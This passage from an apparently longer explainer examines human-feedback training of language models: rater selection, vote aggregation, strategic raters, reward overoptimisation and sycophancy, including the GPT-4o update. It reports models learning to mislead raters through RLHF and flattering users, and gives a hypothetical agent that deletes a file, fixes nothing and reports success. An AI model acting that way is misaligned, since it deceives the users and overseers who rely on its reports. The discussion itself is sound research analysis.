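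The purpose of the ratings matters too. If developers hire raters to apply a written standard, they may welcome any tool that makes the raters more accurate. If they want to know what people prefer, a choice copied from an AI is useless even if it is sensible, because they could have asked the AI directly for much less money. Copying would also lose some of the variety in human opinion. The AI summaries in the Prolific study were much more alike than the human ones, and a reward model trained on similarly uniform ratings would learn little about preferences that the AI doesn't share.

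A developer can record both Ana's first impression and her informed choice by asking her to choose before she sees any AI comments, then letting her revise her choice. If she switches from B to A after the tool points out a dangerous dose, the developer also has the reason for the change. Peer scoring could use the first choice alone. Ana could still consult her own chatbot before making that choice, but she has less reason to if she knows the tool will help her afterwards.

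## Whose approval is counted, and how should it be added up?

Even if every rater is a real, distinct person who judges the answers unaided, the raters can differ greatly from the people who use the model. Suppose half of a chatbot's users live in country X, where 80% of people prefer answer A, and half live in country Y, where 30% do. Across all users, 55% prefer A. If 90% of the verified raters live in X, 75% of the ratings will favour A, and the Bradley–Terry reward gap will be 1.10 instead of 0.20.

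The developer could correct this by giving each rater in Y nine times the weight of a rater in X. That would require proof of each rater's country and would correct only for country. The raters in Y may be the people who read English, find the pay attractive or don't mind having their eyes scanned, and other people in Y may think differently.

### Recruiting people who disagree

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many of them on values or controversial subjects, and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers matched their UK and US samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran separate studies in 33 countries so that those with the most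 Prolific workers would not dominate. The pool still leaned white, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model placed seven ranks lower among participants in Asia than overall, and another placed seven ranks higher among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels that each chose one model for everybody. Panels drawn from a single group tended to choose models that served other people less well. A panel of 100 white Americans seemed to do better for the US population on average than a representative panel of 100, but it left non-white Americans worse off. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's top choice only 45% of the time when they saw it beside up to three others.

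A representative pool is not enough if the answers on offer are all alike. For Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, the polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in all. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People in every country differed widely. The 21 language models in the study did not. Their English answers leaned almost entirely towards secular and individualist values, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. (An AI judge classified the models' answers, and it was right 80–91% of the time on answers the researchers had labelled, so the figure is approximate.)

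Sampling four answers from a model in the way developers usually do produced a set with a traditional answer only 15% of the time on average. A grieving user who wants a religious reply can't choose one if none of the answers is religious. When the researchers instead asked a single model to write four answers representing diverse values, 60% of sets included a traditional answer.

Meta used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. A data-labelling platform hired them at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and a subset of 2,215 people is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how much people disagree about the same answers, which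 they can't do with most preference datasets because those have only one label per prompt.

### What does one reward model do with disagreement?

Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and get 1 unit more benefit from it than from B, while 40% prefer B and get 3 units more from it than from A. Choosing A yields an average benefit of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, while choosing B yields 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. But a reward model learns only from the choices, so training still favours A.

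*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly better for most users but much worse for the students who need the grant.

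A user's income is an example of what the researchers call hidden context, meaning something that affects the ratings but is missing from the reward model's training data. They prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, no matter how many there are. But if people differ only by random noise that is similar for every answer, ordinary preference learning does rank the answers by average benefit.

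Asking people how strongly they feel, as PRISM did with sliders, supplies some of the missing information. But two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores, such as 80 and 60, and if strong feelings count for more, raters have a reason to exaggerate.

### RLHF as an election

With more than two answers, ordinary preference learning doesn't always rank the majority's favourite first either. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, it ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

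Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share of votes in each comparison | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

B wins, although 60 of the 100 raters think A is the best answer. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these votes gives B a reward about 0.3 higher than A's. Without C as an option, A would have won by 0.41. Nobody ranks C first, but including it changes the winner, so whoever generates the candidate answers can influence the result without voting.

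A's supporters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences, even though they are all real people who vote once on each pair. If 21 of the 60 say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 59.5% and A wins.

The Borda result depends on how developers collect the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites later work showing that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. Developers can also choose the voting rule explicitly instead of leaving it as a side effect of the Bradley–Terry formula. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs training penalties that correspond to different classical voting rules.

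Another alternative is Nash learning from human feedback, which aims to produce a model whose answers people would prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how much average benefit different methods can lose in the worst case. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, and RLHF's losses can be exponentially worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting version. But even Nash learning would choose A in the 60–40 case, because it too learns from which answers people choose, not from how much the choice matters to them.

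### Modelling groups and individuals

Developers can instead try to represent the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters disagreed or applied conflicting criteria. They tested this on Anthropic's early dataset, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds of judgment scored a harmful answer above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into breaking its rules. When the researchers scored each answer near the bottom of its predicted range, the rate fell to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points.

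A wide range still doesn't show what any particular person wants. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, use a few of a person's ratings to estimate a set of numbers, z, that summarises their tastes. The reward then depends on both the answer and the person:

P(A preferred to B by this person) = σ( r(A, z) − r(B, z) )

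They report that this predicted the preferences of varied users 10–25% better than existing methods. The method needs no names or demographic details, only several ratings that the developer knows came from the same person. A service-specific pseudonym provides that link unless the account is rented or shared, in which case z describes a mixture of people.

A developer who knew what each group wanted, and how much, would still have to decide what to do about it. In the 60–40 case the options compare as follows:

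| Policy | Benefit to each of the 60% | Benefit to each of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A, the majority's choice | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Always B, the greatest total | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| A three-quarters of the time, the best for the worse-off group | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Each person's own preference | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |

Personalisation works well for the length or tone of an answer, because nobody has to give anything up. But when one user's answer affects somebody else, as when a user wants help writing abusive messages, the developer needs a common rule, and people will disagree about what it should be.

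### Can one rater steer the model?

Someone who cares about the common rule may misreport their preferences to influence it. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how in an example with two raters. In a concrete version of that example, Ana, the rater from earlier sections, cares only about detail, and another rater, Ben, cares only about warmth. The developer estimates each rater's preferences separately and chooses the answer with the highest total value.

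| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to Ana | Value to Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both rate honestly, A wins. But Ana can rate other pairs of answers as though warmth annoyed her as much as detail pleases her. The developer then estimates that A is worth 0 to her, because its warmth cancels out its detail. A's apparent total falls to 0.5 and B wins. Ana's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0.

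With more raters, the damage can be greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one strategic rater, however many others there are, makes the outcome almost as bad as possible for the group. The rater pretends to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but accompanies the answer they want. The other raters are indifferent to the feature, so their ratings don't offset the exaggeration.

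A developer might therefore want a method under which raters never gain by lying, which economists call strategyproof. But this requirement is very restrictive. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result in voting theory, and its extension to rules that involve chance. Under these results, a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

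Suppose 100 raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth almost 1 to everyone. The compromise has a total value of nearly 100. A rule that follows one rater picks that rater's favourite, which has a total value of about 1. Choosing between two fixed answers doesn't help, because the compromise is unlikely to be one of them when there are many possible answers. So in the worst case, a strategyproof method with k raters does k times worse than the best policy.

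That is a worst case, and the loss is much smaller when raters broadly agree. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies strategyproof methods, including random dictatorship, which picks a rater by lottery and follows that person's preferences. Raters gain nothing by lying, because a rater's report matters only if they are picked, and then it is followed. In the 60–40 case, random dictatorship gives an average benefit of 0.84, more than the majority's choice but less than B.

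### Settling for nearly strategyproof

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise in which the developer estimates how much weight each rater puts on each feature, then takes the median weight for each feature. If three raters weight warmth at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the median is 0.5. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 100, the average jumps to about 34, but the median is still 0.5.

The method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to infer the weights from a limited number of ratings. The guaranteed limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings per person, so halving the limit takes four times as many ratings. The method therefore works poorly with small quotas per person, as peer scoring does. The proof also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently of the others.

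Another weakness is that the median ignores strength of feeling. If a preference for A counts as positive and one for B as negative, the median in the 60–40 case is +1, which favours A, while the average is −0.6, which favours B. The researchers' guarantee of a good outcome relies on the median settling close to the average as more raters join, which won't happen if one side consistently feels more strongly.

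Other approaches try to give raters an incentive to answer honestly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes adapted from auctions, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes adjusting raters' influence over time instead of paying them for each answer.

Verifying the raters doesn't solve the problem, because the theorem already assumes k distinct people who each report for themselves. Ana's credential is genuine, she has one account, and she chose every answer herself. Verification stops her from taking several of the k places, and in a large pool one person usually has little to gain by lying, but an organised group can still agree to misreport together. These results prove what raters could gain but don't measure what they do. A contractor paid by the hour may not care how the model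 turns out, so the risk is probably greater among people who volunteer because they care.

### Asking people for principles

Some projects ask the public what rules an AI should follow, instead of which of two answers is better. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to write and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, a website where people agree or disagree with one another's statements. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

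Software split the participants into two groups according to their voting patterns. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. If 90% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.81. If 99% of one group and 50% of the other agreed with a second statement, and the first group contained four-fifths of the participants, overall support would still be 89%, but the score would be only about 0.5. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have passed.

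*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If a minority that makes up 10% of each group objects to a statement, the statement still passes.

The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The public's model showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, so the public's principles replaced only part of the feedback.

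The team relied on the survey company PureSpectrum to establish who took part. Its records let them match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race. They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded people whom the technology may affect just as much.

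OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with at least 500 participants each. It asked for "broadly representative" groups and said applications would be considered for their measures against fake accounts, among other things, but it left each team to decide how to select people. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to technology. Some found that participants recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and so more supportive of how models behave. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

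The teams also ran into conflicts between majorities and minorities with stronger feelings. In one project, a few participants in every session strongly opposed restricting what AI assistants may answer, and majority votes produced results they strongly disliked. Another team let people spread voting tokens over many statements. If 60 people who mildly prefer A use one token each and 40 who strongly prefer B use three each, B wins by 120 to 60. Everyone gets the same number of tokens, so people who use many on one question have fewer for the rest. A person with a second account would get a second set of tokens, so this method also depends on counting each person only once.

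OpenAI later ran its own study, *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. Participants had to be able to read English, which OpenAI acknowledges biased the selection, and about a third lived in the US. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of an AI model applying OpenAI's written rules for its models. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI drafted changes to the rules, then adopted some and rejected or postponed others after an internal review. It did not ask the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

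### Equal votes or more weight for experts?

The best argument for equal votes is that many questions about an AI's behaviour have no expert answer. A doctorate, for example, doesn't make someone a better judge of how blunt a chatbot should be. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that people who disagree about values can still accept principles that come from a fair process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Equal votes are also easy to audit, whereas a developer who sets the weights can skew the result by deciding who counts as an expert.

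Giving every rater an equal vote can fail badly on factual questions. Suppose a common misconception leaves each lay rater with a 45% chance of recognising the correct medical answer. If their judgements are independent, a majority of 101 such raters will be right about 16% of the time, and adding more raters makes the majority less likely to be right. A majority of three doctors, each right 90% of the time, will be right 97% of the time. If the lay raters were each right 55% of the time, their majority would be right about 84% of the time, so the argument for experts depends on how well ordinary people can judge the question.

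Which argument applies depends on whether the raters' role is to extend the developer's judgement, supply evidence or exercise authority. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* points out that researchers seldom say which they intend. A project may need raters in more than one role. For example, doctors can judge whether a chatbot's advice about a dose is correct, but the public has a better claim to decide whether the chatbot should give such advice to anyone who asks.

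A developer could also give more weight to the people a decision affects most. OpenAI suggested in its 2023 call for proposals that questions about minority groups may need more participants from those groups. In the admissions example, low-income students would get a larger say over whether the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant. An anonymous credential from the grant programme could show which raters qualify.

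## Does approval measure what people value?

People can approve of answers that are bad for them by their own standards, and a developer can't fix this by adding up approval more carefully. Approval is a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing they care about. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An answer that Ana, the rater from earlier sections, likes is usually better than one she dislikes, but that may stop being true once a developer has trained a model hard to produce answers she will like.

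### Where approval and value come apart

Raters often see only part of what an AI did. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but it looked like a grasp on video, so they approved. Someone rating what an AI agent did on a computer may see even less, perhaps only the agent's own summary.

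Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical account of such mistakes. They describe the AI's behaviour as a list of features, each present to some degree, and assume that the rater attaches a fixed worth to each feature. Then

true value = sum of (worth of each feature × how far it is present)

rating = sum of (worth of each feature × how far the rater believes it is present)

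Suppose Ana asks an agent to fix a bug. A fix is worth 10 to her, and losing one of her files is worth −20. The agent deletes a file, fixes nothing and reports success. Ana believes the report and rates the work 10, although its true value to her is −20. If the developer attributes her rating to what the agent did, training will teach the agent to delete files. But a developer who knows what Ana believed can attribute the rating to the fix she imagined, and correctly learn that a fix is worth 10 to her.

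Her rating still contains no information about lost files, because she didn't know there were any. Lang and Forré use the term "ambiguity" for what feedback leaves undetermined. They prove that the ambiguity disappears if the developer can produce every combination of features that can really occur by adding and subtracting the rater's beliefs about the cases she has seen. In this example, one more case is enough. The developer shows Ana a session in which the agent fixed the bug but visibly deleted a file, and she rates it −10. Subtracting the 10 for the fix leaves −20 for the file. The developer can now value the first session correctly, even though Ana never found out about its lost files.

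The method requires the developer to know what raters believe. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has even a list of the features people use. They suggest that the internal workings of a large AI model might be a good enough substitute, but have not tried it.

Raters also make predictable errors, because they check what is easy to check. In a pilot study for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people judging computer programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each one. A program that fails only on complicated inputs would pass them all.

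Most people rate advice before anyone has acted on it. If a chatbot encourages Ana to leave her job, she can press thumbs-up within seconds, but she may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

Even a well-informed preference can differ from what someone values on reflection. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires, like an addict who wants a drug and wants not to want it. A student may care more about learning to write but still prefer the chatbot that writes her essay for her, and her thumbs-up records only that preference.

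### How much of a high score is value?

Suppose that an answer's approval equals its value plus error. Part of the error is shared by all raters, such as a common weakness for flattery. The rest is individual, because one rater is tired and another has misread a line. Let value have a variance of 1 from answer to answer, shared error a variance of 1 and individual error a variance of 4. All three are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. If n independent raters give an answer an average score of s, then its expected value is

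s × 1 / (1 + 1 + 4/n)

The fraction is the variance of value divided by the variance of the average score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula with a single source of error. With one rater the fraction is 1/6, so an answer that scores 6 has an expected value of 1. With 100 raters it is about 0.49, and adding more raters can't raise it above 0.5.

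| Independent raters | Fraction of a high score that reflects value | Expected value of the top-scoring answer out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 2.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.29 |

If approval matched value exactly, the top answer would have an expected value of 3.24.

The table assumes that the raters are different people. If one person rates through 100 accounts and makes the same mistakes on each, the fraction stays at 1/6 while the developer believes it is 0.49. Proof of personhood protects against this, but it can't raise the fraction above one half, because genuine raters have the shared error too.

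### When does harder training make a model worse?

In this calculation, choosing more strictly by approval always increases value, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues note that if this were the only kind of error, true quality would never fall as the proxy rose, but in their experiments it did.

Human ratings were too expensive for the measurements they needed, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 comparisons. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers then optimised language models against the smaller ones. At first both the small model's score and the true score rose. As optimisation continued, the true score levelled off and fell, which is overoptimisation. With reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

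R = d · (a − b · ln d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4 it is back to zero, and any further training leaves the model worse than it was at the start.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the damage. The drift penalty described earlier did not raise the best true score available at a given distance from the starting model. It worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

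They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. A rare but very large error can produce this pattern. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits a fault, scoring 10 for approval but having a value of −5, and the rest behave as in the table with unlimited raters. Picking the top-scoring answer out of 10 gives an average value of about 1.0, and out of 100 about 1.1. Out of 1,000, the average falls to about −2.3, because a batch that large has a 63% chance of containing at least one exploit.

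The problem also occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

More ratings help surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a much larger stand-in for people and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the improvement over the starting model grows roughly in proportion to

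√( min( ln M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would therefore increase the improvement by only about 41%, provided that K is large enough. The formula also suggests how far to train, since K should grow in line with ln M. Below that the developer wastes information, and above it the model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

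The stand-in's opinion was correct by definition in these simulations, so they measure how far a reward model departs from the ratings but not how far the ratings depart from what people value. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

### Do models learn to mislead their raters?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the second gap with real people. They used programming problems and questions about long stories, all with known correct answers. Participants judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. All of them practised first and earned more for correct judgements.

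After training, the raters accepted outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. Raters accepted wrong outputs about 24 points more often for the story questions and 18 points more often for the programs. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and cast serious doubt on it. They found that the training software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the stories. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

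When the researchers gave both models the full stories and made other changes, including using a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They blame the text missing from the original stories, but the hacking did not return when they cut the stories again in a further run, so the newer model or another change may have been responsible. They repeated only one of the three original set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people.

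The original study therefore shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more correct if its training gives it no way to be correct. It is weak evidence that this happens in ordinary training on paid ratings. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

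### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also suspects changes to memory and newer training data, so the ratings probably contributed but may not have been enough on their own.

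Approval misled OpenAI again when it tested the update. A small number of users tried it before release and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". Real people had liked the answers, and nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that fake accounts played any part.

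### What has research in 2026 found about flattery?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When the community on a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more critical AI. Those who talked to the flattering AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, they rated its answers 9% higher for quality. Training on those ratings would have rewarded the AI that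 left people less willing to make amends.

The study measured intentions immediately after the conversation, not what people later did. The researchers also did not know who was at fault in these private conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. But the effects were larger in two other experiments, where participants imagined themselves in conflicts that the Reddit community had already judged against them.

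Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that training can amplify a reward model's bias towards agreement, just as it amplifies a small majority among raters. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief 20% of the time before this training, and the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction. With a drift penalty β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁵, or about 148, so the model then agrees 97% of the time.

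To see how often reward models favor agreement with a user's false belief, the researchers added such beliefs to factual questions, using phrases such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". They generated 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each question, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as their theory predicted.

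It is less clear that the raters are to blame. In a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user needed correction. They had an AI grade the answers in three sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's early dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena's votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, the multi-country dataset described in the last section. The gap was often largest where the user was right and deserved agreement.

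The datasets differed most when users were wrong. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. This suggests that raters' preference for flattery depends heavily on who they are and what the developer asks them to do. However, Meta also built Community Alignment, the dataset that came out best. The researchers did not train any models on the three datasets, so a small average preference for agreement could still matter after training amplifies it.

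### Would better raters help?

Recruiting more raters reduces individual error, whereas training them or giving them better tools can reduce shared error. If training halved the variance of the shared error in the earlier calculation, ten raters would give a fraction of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.4), or about 0.53, which is higher than an unlimited number of untrained raters would give. The GPT-4o case offers some support, because OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that ordinary users' approval had not revealed. But the testers did not identify it as sycophancy, and several were more concerned about tone and style.

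An AI assistant can help raters by pointing out a deleted file or running a hundred tests where a person would write two or three. But its mistakes add a new shared error, because every rater gets the same bad advice. If it cuts the variance of the raters' shared error from 1 to 0.3 but adds 0.7 of its own, the developer gains nothing. The risk is greatest when the assistant comes from the same family as the model under review, because it may miss the same problems that model missed.

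Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models would be less sycophantic if people never rated answers to their own prompts, but have not tested this.

### Waiting for the consequences

OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o problem by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). The obvious remedy is to ask raters again later. RateLab could ask Ana a month after a conversation whether the advice had worked out, and use her pseudonym to connect the two ratings.

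Later ratings are less affected by initial enthusiasm but are noisier, because many other things affect how a month turns out. Suppose that waiting cuts the variance of the error raters share from 1 to 0.2 but raises the variance of each rater's individual error from 4 to 20. With one rater, the fraction of a high score that reflects value falls from 0.17 to 0.05. With 100 raters, it rises from 0.49 to 0.71. Delayed feedback therefore needs many independent raters, which makes it more important to know that they are different people.

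Waiting has other problems. Some people won't reply, and those who do may be unusually pleased or unusually angry. Ana knows what happened after she took the advice, but not what would have happened otherwise. If the chatbot convinced her that a quarrel was her sister's fault, she may still believe that a month later and give it another thumbs-up. Advice about careers or children takes years to judge, and by then the developer will have replaced the model.

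### Distrusting uncertain scores

A developer can also make the reward model more cautious, for example by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when their scores for it differ. Suppose five models give answer A an average of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and answer B an average of 3 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves A with 1.8 and B with 1.5, so A ranks higher. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier research in which groups of reward models and other pessimistic adjustments reduced overoptimisation.

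This is a good defence against strange answers like the one-in-a-thousand exploit, provided the models score them differently, but it does little against flattery. If the raters liked flattery, all five models will have learned from the same ratings to score it highly, and their agreement will look like confidence. Caution can also penalise a good answer merely because it is unusual.

### Can written principles replace approval?

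AI feedback lets a developer replace raters' approval with a written rule, such as one telling the model to correct users' mistakes. Shapira and colleagues think their results support feedback based on explicit rules, because sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves. But a written rule is only useful if training and testing enforce it. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update.

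The wording of grading instructions can also bring sycophancy back. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked an AI to write grading instructions for 20 admirable-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained copies of a small language model with each set of instructions, and other copies with instructions that favoured the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in copies trained on the admirable-sounding values and 36.9% in those trained on the opposites, and it was higher for the admirable-sounding value in all 20 pairs.

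Those figures show that the mechanism exists, but not that it is common or large. The researchers deliberately picked values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A copy trained with neutral instructions scored 37.9%, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the reward model's bias and keep agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping sycophancy from increasing. It does not remove any sycophancy the starting model already had. The developer must also detect false beliefs and agreement automatically, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways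 the detector misses, such as by choosing which facts to mention. The researchers have not yet tested the penalty in training.

### Are preferences the wrong target?

Some critics argue that an AI shouldn't aim to satisfy people's preferences, because preferences adapt to circumstances and so are poor evidence of what is good for someone. The philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A system that aims to satisfy preferences can also succeed by changing them, and in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, one conversation shifted how people judged their own conduct. On this view, an AI should aim at people's well-being or at standards suited to its role. A good doctor, for example, wants patients to recover and may have to tell them things they would rather not hear.

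The case for approval starts with the question of who would set those standards. If a developer may overrule Ana because it understands her real interests, it can dismiss any complaint as short-sighted, and she has no way to show that it is mistaken. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Overruling the users would have been right in that case, but the same power would let a company ignore users who objected to something that suited its business. Approval is an unreliable measure, but the people the system is meant to serve control it and can withdraw it.

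Some corrections leave people more control than others. When Lang and Forré's method reinterprets a rating, it changes the developer's account of what Ana believed, but not how much she values each feature. The developer can check the result by showing her the deleted file and asking her to rate again. If she changes her rating, the developer has applied her standard rather than its own.

Conflicts between wants and considered values are harder, because Ana may know all the facts and still be divided. A developer could ask her to approve a general rule, such as "tell me when I'm wrong", and follow it even when she dislikes a correction. That respects her judgement as long as she chose the rule freely and can revoke it. But her choice of rule is also a form of approval, and the AI may have influenced it. Someone who has talked to a flattering chatbot every day for a year may well choose a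 rule that keeps it flattering, and nobody can reliably tell whether that choice reflects a considered value or the effect of the flattery.
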